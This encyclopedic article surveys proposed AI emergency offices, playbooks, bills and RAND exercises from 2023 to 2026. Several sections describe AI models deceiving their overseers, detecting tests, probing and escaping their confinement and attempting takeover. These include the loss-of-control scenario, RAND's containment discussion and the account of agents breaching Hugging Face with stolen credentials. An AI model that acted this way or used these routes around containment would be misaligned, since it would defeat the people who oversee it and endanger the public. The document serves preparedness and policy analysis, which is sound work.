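# Proposals for national AI emergency offices and response plans, 2023–2026

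## What an AI emergency plan is and why governments were asked for one

An AI emergency plan is a government document that sets out in advance which officials will act if an AI system threatens severe harm, what powers they will use and in what order. Governments have long kept such plans for epidemics, floods and cyberattacks. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some officials have argued that governments need them for AI too. By December 2026, the results included think-tank blueprints, bills in the US Congress, a national emergency plan in China that covers AI, and proposals in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

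An AI emergency, in this sense, is an event that an AI system causes or drives, that threatens severe harm, and that leaves the government little time to act. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice can do damage, but it would fall far short of this definition. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) estimate that an AI catastrophe would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, roughly the thresholds that California law and China's disaster-relief plan set for their most serious events.

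The case for planning drew on a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Governments already have playbooks for cyberattacks and communication channels for nuclear threats, but The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, judges that almost nothing comparable exists for AI. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, observed that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, which lack both the national-security experience and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the country. An unprepared government would probably learn of an emergency from a company and then depend on that company to explain it.

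The think tank's analysts also warned against policy that rests solely on speculative fears, and anyone planning for an unprecedented event has to answer that objection. One answer is that a plan costs little and binds nobody until an emergency happens. This is convincing when the plan is a telephone number and a list of experts, but less so when it includes a standing power to shut down a company's product.

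### The four things the proposals ask for

Most of the proposals ask for some combination of an office, written plans, exercises and response options.

The office is usually a lead agency, the one body responsible for coordinating the government's response. Britain has long worked this way. The Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011) assigns each type of emergency to a department, so that everyone knows in advance who leads. That department must identify the risk and ensure that arrangements for planning, response and recovery exist. This model is harder to apply to AI because one event could fall to cyber defenders, health officials, intelligence agencies and trade regulators at once. In the United States, the most relevant bodies are CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the Department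 of Homeland Security, and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI systems for the Commerce Department. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By October 2026 the Trump administration, which now refers to AI as "super intelligence", had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The written part consists of a contingency plan and playbooks. The plan sets out who does what if a given event happens. A playbook turns the plan into ordered steps, contacts and decisions for one kind of event, written simply enough for a tired official to follow at night. Both need a trigger, the finding or event that activates the plan or an emergency power. Without one, officials can spend the first day arguing about whether the emergency has begun.

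Officials test emergency plans through exercises, most commonly tabletop exercises, in which they talk through their decisions together in a fictional crisis.

Response options are measures that officials prepare in advance so that they don't have to invent them under pressure, such as draft orders, draft legislation, shutdown procedures and rosters of experts. A draft emergency order, for example, is a binding government instruction, ready to be issued, that might tell a company to suspend an AI system. Such an order works only if the company is able to obey it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).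 Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) applies the idea of advance preparation to diplomacy, recommending "off-the-shelf" treaty texts that states could adopt quickly once a crisis had made them willing.

Suppose that late on a Saturday, engineers at a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) discover that a model under test has copied itself to rented servers outside the company. The security chief calls the lead agency's 24-hour line. The duty officer checks the playbook, which lists a confirmed copy outside the developer's control as a trigger. She calls two specialists from the roster, who question the engineers and confirm the finding. Before midnight, the head of the agency signs two orders that government lawyers drafted months earlier. One requires the developer to suspend every remaining copy of the model, and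 the other requires the server company to disconnect the machines and keep the logs. He can sign at that hour because the agency learned from a tabletop exercise in the spring that nobody had authority to sign at weekends, and fixed the problem.

Without a lead agency, the security chief would have left messages with three departments, and each might have assumed another was handling the case. Without the drafts, the lawyers would have spent Sunday looking for a legal basis. Without the exercise, the agency would not have discovered the missing signature until that night.

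### Rules, reports and response

Ordinary AI regulation covers normal operation. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar requirement from January 2027. Such rules may make an emergency less likely, but they contain few instructions for responding to one.

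Incident reporting comes closer to an emergency plan. Reporting laws give companies a deadline for telling the government about an incident, usually counted from discovery. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 15 days to report other critical incidents. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York's law allows 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days for an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

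Reporting an AI incident informs officials but does not give them the power to act or a plan for what to do. As The Future Society puts it, "reporting is not response." A university student who had interviewed safety researchers made the same complaint in The Progressive in April 2026, writing that California would receive reports of AI catastrophes but no government body had the power to act on them. Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue that the 24-hour rule enables the state to respond rapidly. Both views can be right, because a fast response requires a fast report as well as powers and plans that someone still has to create.

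Companies have their own response plans, which are easy to confuse with the government's. On 16 October 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body that houses CAISI, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices as running from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting. A company following them would shut down the misbehaving agents, preserve the evidence, check that its containment has worked before restarting anything, and notify the government. A government emergency plan covers what officials do after they are notified.

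Writers use these terms less consistently than the distinctions above suggest. Zhang and colleagues use "emergency preparedness" mainly for prevention, and say they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. Most of the proposals in other countries are about detecting an emergency, protecting people from it and responding to it.

### The emergencies that planners have in mind

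Most proposals cover the same few events. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for a US preparedness unit, covers escape from human control, theft of a powerful model and the use of a model to make biological weapons. Later authors often list cyberattacks alongside biological weapons. The European code adds large-scale manipulation of human behaviour.

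Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or shut down an AI system. The October practices officially define a smaller event, a "control incident", in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. If an outsider hijacks an agent by feeding it hidden commands, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the event falls outside the definition. They also distinguish a control incident, where the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where the computer system is the target. An operator might contain a control incident within minutes, so most would fall well short of loss of control, but they are the most likely early sign of it.

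Model theft is another problem. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it and try to remove its safeguards. An emergency order to the developer would not affect a stolen copy, so officials would have to trace the thief, warn likely targets and work out what someone hostile could do with the model.

In an AI-assisted attack, the attacker is a person and the AI system supplies knowledge or labour. In late 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a cyber-espionage operation against companies and government agencies, though the operation was far below catastrophic scale. Suspending the model might prevent the next such attack, but network defenders would have to respond to the current one, or doctors and public-health laboratories if the weapon were biological.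 This is one reason planners worry so much about who leads the response.

### The scientists' statement of September 2024

The request became international at the third International Dialogues on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western researchers held in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the governance scholars Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins.

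IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked each state, as an initial step, to develop authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its own territory. These authorities would then draw up a global contingency plan together. Under the heading "Emergency Preparedness Agreements and Institutions", the statement called for an international body to bring national safety authorities together and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure by developers, and tripwires, which are warning thresholds fixed in advance. Experts and authorities would also establish incident reporting and contingency plans. The body might later enforce standards, for instance by making market access conditional on compliance.

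The signatories wanted this work done "regardless of their development timescale", however soon or late advanced systems arrive. People who disagree about whether dangerous AI is two years away or twenty can therefore still agree to write a plan. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, called the statement the first consensus of its kind between leading scientists of East and West, but he co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting and is likely to favor it. Zhang and colleagues offer better evidence of its standing in China, since they cite it, with its Chinese signatories, as part of a broad agreement there that the country should prepare. The statement bound no government, however, and did not specify which body in any country should take the call or who could order a system shut down.

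### From 2023 to December 2026

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 instructed US agencies to develop tests of AI capabilities and examine threats to critical infrastructure. The proposal for a US preparedness unit followed in July 2024 and the Venice statement in September. China issued draft guidelines for emergencies at generative-AI services in December 2024 and a national emergency plan covering AI security in February 2025. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that directed NIST to work on incident response. China issued its final guidelines that September, and California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 the same month. On 4 December 2025 more than 140 officials and experts met in London for a roundtable on AI governance (The Future Society, 2026), and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that month. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI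 platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the Kill Switch Act. On 12 October the British government announced the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They included new incident-response work and changes to legislation, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). The US agencies' ten practices followed four days later, and NIST's road map for updating its incident-response guidance followed in November. That month US voters gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also noted a new cross-party House caucus whose members mean to act as a rapid-response body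 when AI systems malfunction. On 26 November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Warning time

The usefulness of any of these plans depends on warning time, the interval between the first sign a government could act on and the point at which harm can no longer be prevented. Response time is the sum of the company's delay in reporting, the officials' delay in deciding, and the time an order needs to take effect. The government can prevent the harm only if response time is shorter than warning time.

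A plan helps by shortening *D*. Suppose a company reports 24 hours after the first sign, officials with a plan decide in six hours, and their order takes another six to work. *D* is then 36 hours. Officials without a plan might need four days to settle who is in charge and which law applies, making *D* 126 hours. If the warning time is three days, only the government with a plan can prevent the harm. If it is two weeks, both can. If it is ten hours, neither can, and the plan can only help to limit the damage. Emergency planning therefore helps most when the warning time is between the two values of *D*, and much of the disagreement over these proposals is about how many real emergencies would fall in that range.

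At a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, some warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports an emergency playbook but adds that it would have to cope with the difficulty of attributing an incident to an AI system. Doubt about the cause also uses up warning time.

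The reporting deadline in the example takes up two-thirds of the prepared government's 36 hours, so shortening it would help more than speeding up government decisions. When *W* is only minutes, even a shorter deadline would not help, and only measures that run without waiting for a person are fast enough. The October practices include one such measure, which is that a company's systems should shut down the affected agents automatically and pause similar ones.

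## The 2024 proposal for a US AI emergency preparedness unit

A July 2024 paper by Wasil and three colleagues, based at Georgetown University, the research group Convergence Analysis and elsewhere, was an early proposal combining several of these ideas. They proposed a federal unit that would watch for dangerous AI capabilities, write contingency plans and alert the President. They developed the proposal by imagining emergencies and asking where the government would fail.

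The 2024 proposal adapts scenario analysis, which policymakers use to rehearse events they cannot predict. For each threat, it describes a plausible scenario, examines how the federal government would detect the threat and could respond to or prevent it, and lists the gaps. Each scenario specifies the same background details, such as what the AI system can do, how cautious its developer is and how much officials understand.

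Planning from scenarios spares planners from estimating probabilities, but an author can write a gap into a scenario and then treat it as a finding. In the loss-of-control scenario, worried employees don't know whom in government to call, and the recommendations include a hotline. In this case there was also outside evidence, since former OpenAI and DeepMind employees had said in a public letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns.

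Five assumptions lie behind the scenarios:

1. AI progress could accelerate rapidly once AI systems can do AI research.
2. AI systems could develop capabilities that endanger national security, and researchers may be unable to steer progress towards harmless ones only.
3. The most powerful systems could be agents, with goals and a model of the world, that make some decisions on their own.
4. Capabilities could grow faster than the techniques for controlling them.
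5. Developers may be unable to control which goals those agents acquire.

Wasil and colleagues argue that if even some of these assumptions hold, there are risks worth preparing for, and that planners should look for "plausibility, not certainty". That is fair for the assumptions as a whole, but some scenarios depend on more of them than others. The loss-of-control scenario needs nearly all five, while the bioweapon scenario needs only the second, so a reader who finds the idea of machines with goals fanciful could still want a plan for the bioweapon scenario. The third assumption looked more speculative in 2024 than it did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

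### The loss-of-control scenario

The scenario begins with a model that matches human experts on every software-engineering benchmark of 2024. Its developer uses it as a research assistant, which makes the company's AI research two to three times faster. Preliminary estimates suggest that the next model would make the research ten times faster.

The company's tests show that the new model can tell when it is being evaluated, is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably, and can find new holes in the software that confines it. Safety staff fear that it will soon copy itself to an outside data centre. The model also suggests improvements to its own confinement. These seem to work, but the scientists don't always understand why and have no reliable way to check them.

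The safety team asks for a slowdown or a pause. Management refuses, arguing that a less cautious rival would soon build the same thing and that the company needs its best research tool to solve the control problem first. Thousands of experiments follow. Fewer employees understand them, and those who formally approve the model's proposals have no time to examine them. Within "a few days to a few months" the system far surpasses the best human scientists, and by then its earlier versions have designed most of its safeguards. It wins the executives' trust with breakthroughs, persuades them to give it more computing power, and eventually tries to take over.

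In the authors' example, the takeover involves engineered pandemics. They concede that this version "on its own seems quite unlikely", and little in their recommendations depends on it. They think the best time to intervene is much earlier, before AI-driven research starts to accelerate itself.

Under the proposal, officials would try to detect dangerous capabilities early by interviewing researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly, because those researchers usually see new capabilities first. Government testers would provide more evidence, though in 2024 they relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. President Biden's executive order required developers to report the results of safety tests but did not require them to run any, and a company that noticed a dangerous capability outside a formal test did not have to report it. President Trump revoked the order in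 January 2025. Officials would also use information from whistleblowers and public sources, including signs that someone is buying AI hardware unusually fast.

Monthly interviews suit only the slower scenario. A warning sign that appears at a random time between interviews waits about fifteen days, on average, before an official can ask about it. That is soon enough if the system takes three months to get beyond its developers' control, but usually too late if it takes five days. The paper also proposes two faster channels, a hotline that employees can call immediately and auditors stationed inside the company. An auditor who attended the meeting at which management overruled the safety team could report it the same day.

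Wasil and colleagues give officials 48 hours after detecting the warning signs to halt development of the system, secure its weights and convene AI and national-security experts. They do not say which law would let an official order the halt. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for legal powers that month in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, but for tracking and licensing AI models. They found the most promise in statutes such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry for national defence, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers foreign threats. They concluded that a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, led by Senator Mitt Romney, likewise recorded a warning that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond". Wasil and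 colleagues acknowledge the problem in their conclusion, saying that before an emergency begins, the government may need to know where the major data centres are and have the power to shut one down.

The proposal is openly speculative about what would happen after the first two days. It predicts that the United States would nationalise the most dangerous AI development and explore a verifiable treaty with China. If that failed, the country might run a national project while denying China chips and algorithms, though the proposal acknowledges that the resulting race could leave scientists too little time to make such systems safe. It describes almost no measures between a 48-hour halt and nationalisation. For example, an official who had stopped one company's model would need to know within about a week what evidence would justify letting the company restart it.

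### Stolen weights and a bioweapon

In the theft scenario, a more careful company has a similar model and wants to pause for several months to build safeguards. Before it can, a foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. The foreign power may then lose control of them or use them to attack other countries.

For theft of a powerful model, Wasil and colleagues focus mainly on prevention, because the United States could not undo a theft without the cooperation of everyone who held a copy. A completed theft is easier to detect than a planned one, but detecting it then is much less useful. They therefore want intelligence agencies to look for signs that a foreign state knows about such a model and intends to steal it. The government could then order a security lockdown of the data centre, warn off the suspected attacker through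 diplomacy, or pre-emptively disrupt its cyber operations. For the most dangerous systems, it might confine research to a secure national laboratory with security clearances and isolated networks.

In the bioweapon scenario, the developer publishes the model's weights itself. Its tests have found dangerous capabilities and its engineers have added safeguards, but its scientists disagree about whether the safeguards will hold, and its executives side with those who think they will. Within a few months someone finds a cheap way around them. The model can then help people design pathogens that spread easily, incubate for a long time and kill many of those infected, with genetic sequences that existing DNA screening would miss. Interviews or whistleblowers could have alerted officials to the dispute. The paper again suggests preventive measures, saying the government could forbid the release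 of such weights or require the developer to show first that the risks are acceptably low. These rules would apply only to the small number of models that pose credible national-security risks.

The paper is right that the weights could not be recalled, but laboratories could still update their screening, hospitals could look for unusual infections, and the government could stockpile treatments. The paper describes a federal preparedness system whose five missions include mitigation, response and recovery, but its bioweapon scenario has no section on any of these three. A unit that followed the paper closely would be able to advise developers before a release but would have little guidance for hospitals afterwards.

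### The ten recommendations

The authors divide an emergency into detection, when officials receive information about a threat; escalation, when they recognise the threat and report it to senior officials; and response. They group most of their recommendations by stage.

| What the government would do | Stage |
|---|---|
| Interview employees of frontier developers regularly | Detection |
| Staff at least one hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies | Detection, escalation |
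| Place auditors inside companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants | Detection |
| Set up an AI emergency preparedness unit | Detection, escalation, response |
| Build expertise through briefings, hearings and training | Detection, escalation, response |
| Write plans for specific scenarios, with triggers | Escalation, response |
| Hold regular drills | Escalation, response |
| Make sure developers protect model weights | Prevention |
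| Settle which agency does what | Response |
| Agree red lines and emergency channels with other countries | None given |

Escalation is the stage other planners most easily overlook. A junior official may receive an alarming report and not know where to send it. Even if the report reaches a senior official, that person may not recognize the danger, because "this model is very good at AI research" does not describe a weapon.

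The unit would cover all three stages. It would forecast capabilities that matter for security, keep in regular contact with frontier developers, write the plans, coordinate with other agencies, advise Congress and alert the President in an emergency. Its staff would combine technical AI knowledge with experience in risk management, emergency preparedness and defence. The proposal does not say which department would house the unit, what law would create it or how much it would cost. It does suggest roles for existing bodies: the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) was already building teams to test frontier models, it or CISA could interview developers' employees, and CISA's incident-reporting platform could host the hotline. The unit's location matters because an office near the President can get his attention quickly, while an existing agency already has investigators, lawyers and overnight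 staff. Its legal powers matter more. In the loss-of-control scenario, a unit with no right to information would depend on the same managers who had overruled their own safety team.

Each plan would include a simple flowchart, guidance on the most important actions, and contact details for AI companies and the firms that supply their computing power. The plans would be modeled on the Department of Transportation's *Emergency Response Guidebook*, which firefighters consult at chemical spills. They might also include triggers, or "red-lines". The proposal specifies none, although the tenfold acceleration of research in its own story is an obvious candidate. Setting such a threshold would have meant specifying who measures the acceleration and whether a company could dispute the measurement.

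The proposal recommends tabletop exercises and written agreements to settle agency roles before an emergency, which may leave only days or weeks to respond. An existing example is the agreement on radiological emergencies between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Drills would also show whether a warning reaches the right person, and would give staff practice. As a first step, officials could add AI to FEMA's existing preparedness system.

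The paper concludes that the government can invest in emergency preparedness "without affecting innovation". This is plausible for the unit, the plans and the drills, but hard to believe for resident inspectors, isolated data centres or a ban on publishing certain model weights. Those measures matter most when a threat moves fast or its effects cannot be undone.

### The pandemic office as a model

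A month earlier, Wasil had explained the origin of the idea of a unit in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, an article in Georgetown Security Studies Review. He objected that Biden's order told agencies to test AI models but not what to do if a test found a serious danger. The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created after COVID-19, seemed to be a model for filling that gap.

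The 2024 proposal borrows five features from the White House pandemic preparedness office. That office has a broad mandate covering any biological threat, so an unfamiliar one is not left without a responsible agency. It clarifies which agency does what, advises on international cooperation and runs drills. It also sits in the Executive Office of the President and is the President's principal adviser on pandemics, which should speed up decisions after a warning.

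Wasil acknowledged limits to the comparison with biological threats. Scientists understand pathogens far better than they understand frontier AI models, and many of the AI systems that worry him most do not exist yet. The law already confines dangerous biological research to verified facilities, whereas private companies build the most powerful AI. AI emergencies, such as a stolen model or a rogue one, also vary more than pandemics do, so an AI office would need a wider range of plans and experts.

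The pandemic office later lost its staff, a difficulty he did not foresee. According to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, it had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and was empty from mid-2025. Think Global Health described this as dismantling an institution that Congress had required. It also noted that the biosecurity expert whom several outlets had named as the office's director had instead joined the National Security Council, from which he resigned that July. In 2026 the White House sent one health official and a second biosecurity specialist to the office. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run it as "an army of one".

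Even a statute does not guarantee a working office. A unit placed beside the President has access while he is interested but is vulnerable when he or his successor is not. An AI unit would face the same risk, and its staff would be harder to replace because companies compete for the same people.

### The Center for AI Policy's emergency powers

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for binding safety law, had started with legal powers instead. Its *Model Legislation*, published in April 2024, offered Congress a draft Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act with permits for advanced AI, hardware monitoring, a new federal agency and emergency powers.

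According to the blogger TheZvi's *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading of the draft, an emergency declaration could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, stop frontier AI work, require safety precautions, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. It could also take any other action, consistent with the act, that the agency's head thought necessary against "an imminent major security risk". A person who ignored an emergency order without taking the steps in their power to comply would commit a felony, which TheZvi said carried 10 to 25 years in prison.

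Accounts of the draft differ on who could declare the emergency. TheZvi describes it as the President's decision, while The Federalist (2024), in a hostile article, attributes the power to the new agency alone. Green-Lowe (2024), the Center's director, wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, a reply to another critic, that the powers would lapse after two months unless the President approved them. The agency could apparently act first and seek approval later, which helps to reconcile the two accounts. That would save hours or days in a fast emergency, but it would also let an appointed official halt a large part of an industry for two months.

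Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the draft an unconstitutional system of prior restraint. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said he had never read a more authoritarian piece of technology legislation, and he elaborated his case in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Among other things, he objected to a clause that would let the agency reissue a rule Congress had struck down after changing one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. TheZvi agreed that this clause should be removed.

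TheZvi defended the draft's emergency powers. He argued that a President who believes an AI system is about to cause a catastrophe must be able to stop it without waiting for Congress to pass a law. He granted that governments sometimes invent emergencies to use emergency powers. His argument is strong for an order against a particular system or project but much weaker for a nationwide moratorium or an open-ended final clause, and a narrower bill could have omitted both.

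The Center for AI Policy also offered Congress a smaller plan, *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), which acknowledged that an election year left little time for major laws. One of its three short proposals would require emergency preparedness for present and future AI threats. In October, as Hurricane Milton approached Florida, the Center's *Preparedness* (2024) urged the government to rehearse for AI catastrophes as it already did for storms and cyberattacks.

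The proposal's two examples differ in how much warning officials had. Florida's governor declared a state of emergency days before the hurricane made landfall, because forecasters had predicted it. The faulty CrowdStrike software update came without warning in July 2024. It disabled millions of Windows computers and cost the largest US companies an estimated $5.4 billion. Officials can practise for both kinds of emergency, but for one like the CrowdStrike outage they would be practising recovery.

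### What later proposals took up

By early December 2026, no federal law had created the unit that Wasil and colleagues described. Other parts of the 2024 proposals reappeared, though it is difficult to show that later drafters took them from these papers. RAND later wrote a plan and ran an exercise for AI that escapes human control. The Center for AI Policy (2025) kept the emergency powers in a new model bill, added compensation for innocent parties, and exempted developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. In *Model Legislation*, the group called the bill "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was then discussing, but also roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity.

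By July 2026, a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, provided for emergency orders. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), very large frontier developers would have to retain independent verifiers with access to their records at any time. A verifier who found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. The bill defines a trigger and gives an official the power to act on it, both of which the 2024 paper lacked. But its process is slower, since the referral alone could take longer than the 48 hours in which Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to halt the system.

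## RAND's plan and exercise for AI that escapes human control

In 2025 researchers at RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, studied the most speculative of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, an AI system that escapes human control. One team examined how developers and governments could notice a loss of control, raise the alarm and contain the system. Another ran an exercise in which officials and analysts advised a fictional President about a cyberattack that turned out to be the work of rogue AI agents.

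Somani, Friedman and colleagues argued in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025) that loss of control is increasingly plausible because researchers have seen warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. These abilities could later help a model evade its overseers, although showing them in a laboratory does not mean it has escaped control.

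### Detection, escalation and containment

Developers do most of the detection by testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards, and independent evaluators check only a limited part of that work. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone can modify a copy of an openly published model and run it unmonitored. Somani and colleagues also found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, how safeguards would interact with them, or which warning signs are most useful.

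RAND's most important finding for emergency planners is that developers' safety frameworks take different approaches to escalating a risk, and there is no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. If a model under test copied itself to an unauthorised server and engineers deleted the copy within an hour, one company might log a security bug, while another might stop all work on the model. An official who received both reports would have no standard for deciding whether either was an emergency.

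Later publications have tried to supply a standard. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes degrees of loss of control, and *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), uses warning levels that run up to 5. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes immediate escalation when a developer loses control of a system, before anyone has confirmed harm. These approaches can lead to different responses to the same event. IST's analysts placed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face at Level 2, but under the post's rule officials would arguably have escalated it at once, because OpenAI's agents had left their test environment without permission.

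The gap at the containment stage is technical. Firewalls block unapproved connections, endpoint-detection software monitors individual computers for suspicious activity, and malware detection scans for harmful code. Somani and colleagues consider these tools essential but possibly insufficient. They add that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. An agent may have valid passwords and permission to use the network, so its first steps can look like ordinary work. If a firewall blocks one route, the agent can look for another, and switching off one computer achieves little if copies are running elsewhere.

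The Hugging Face breach offers some evidence on both sides. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw, used stolen credentials and kept track of their work on public text-sharing and file-sharing sites, which many firewalls would allow. Hugging Face still detected and contained the intrusion, relying substantially on its own AI-based defences. The paper cautions that an organisation with weaker defences could have suffered much greater damage. The agents also seem to have been trying to complete a test rather than to escape for good. In September 2026 it was still unknown whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

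Somani and colleagues assign the work to developers, governments and the government institutes that test AI systems, such as CAISI:

| Stage | Who would act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Governments, with developers and others | Agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it |
| Detection | Developers and researchers | Build standard benchmarks and make them more reliable |
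| Detection | Governments | Improve information sharing and track computing resources |
| Escalation | Developers | Write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly |
| Escalation | Governments | Consider mandatory reporting; create disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers |
| Escalation | Developers, AI institutes and government departments | Coordinate across sectors and borders |
| Containment | Developers | Prepare rapid and flexible containment measures |
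| Containment | Developers and others | Research better containment methods |
| Containment | Developers, outside researchers and AI institutes | Prioritise safety work, including validated safety cases |
| Containment | Governments | Strengthen security around model weights and algorithms |
| Containment | Governments and developers | Foster a safety culture and secure design |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Tracking computing resources matters because an escaped model needs machines to run on, and unexplained demand for them could be a warning sign even if the model's developer reports nothing.

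These recommendations leave the containment tools with the developer. That makes sense while the developer still controls the computers and wants to stop the system. It doesn't help if managers overrule their own safety team, as Wasil and colleagues imagined, or once copies are running on someone else's machines. An official would then need the power to issue an emergency order, which the recommendations don't include. The recommendation on reporting has had more success, as California's rules show.

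### The "robot insurgency" exercise

RAND's exercise shows what officials might ask for if containment had already failed. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions held over two months from spring 2025. The sessions required no preparation. Between 11 and 14 players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The players represented the interests of their assigned offices but did not have to imitate the people who had held them.

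Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. All 11 players in the fourth session had government experience, compared with one of the 12 in the third. RAND set the crisis 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that politics, technology and the country's vulnerabilities would have changed little.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and similar attacks are under way around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later, after the government has confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories.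 They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

Players first struggled to determine who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players had to choose a response before they knew who was behind the attack. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them to act more aggressively. These pressures could lead a government to retaliate against the wrong country.

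The real breach in July 2026 gives some idea of how long attribution can take. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had entered its systems, and a joint disclosure on 21 July identified OpenAI's models as the source. Attribution took those five days even with the cooperation of an American company that presumably held the records, and an adversary would be less cooperative.

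Players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which would let a government act in the first hours without guessing at the culprit. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But isolating a data centre disrupts everyone who depends on it, and players wanted better estimates of the economic and social harm their emergency actions would cause.

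In every session, players questioned whether the government could carry out a wide shutdown of computer-controlled physical systems, and they wanted to target the riskiest ones instead. They didn't know which systems those were or which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. This may be partly because the current officials RAND invited came from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, but not from Homeland Security. That department houses both CISA and FEMA, and its staff might have had better answers.

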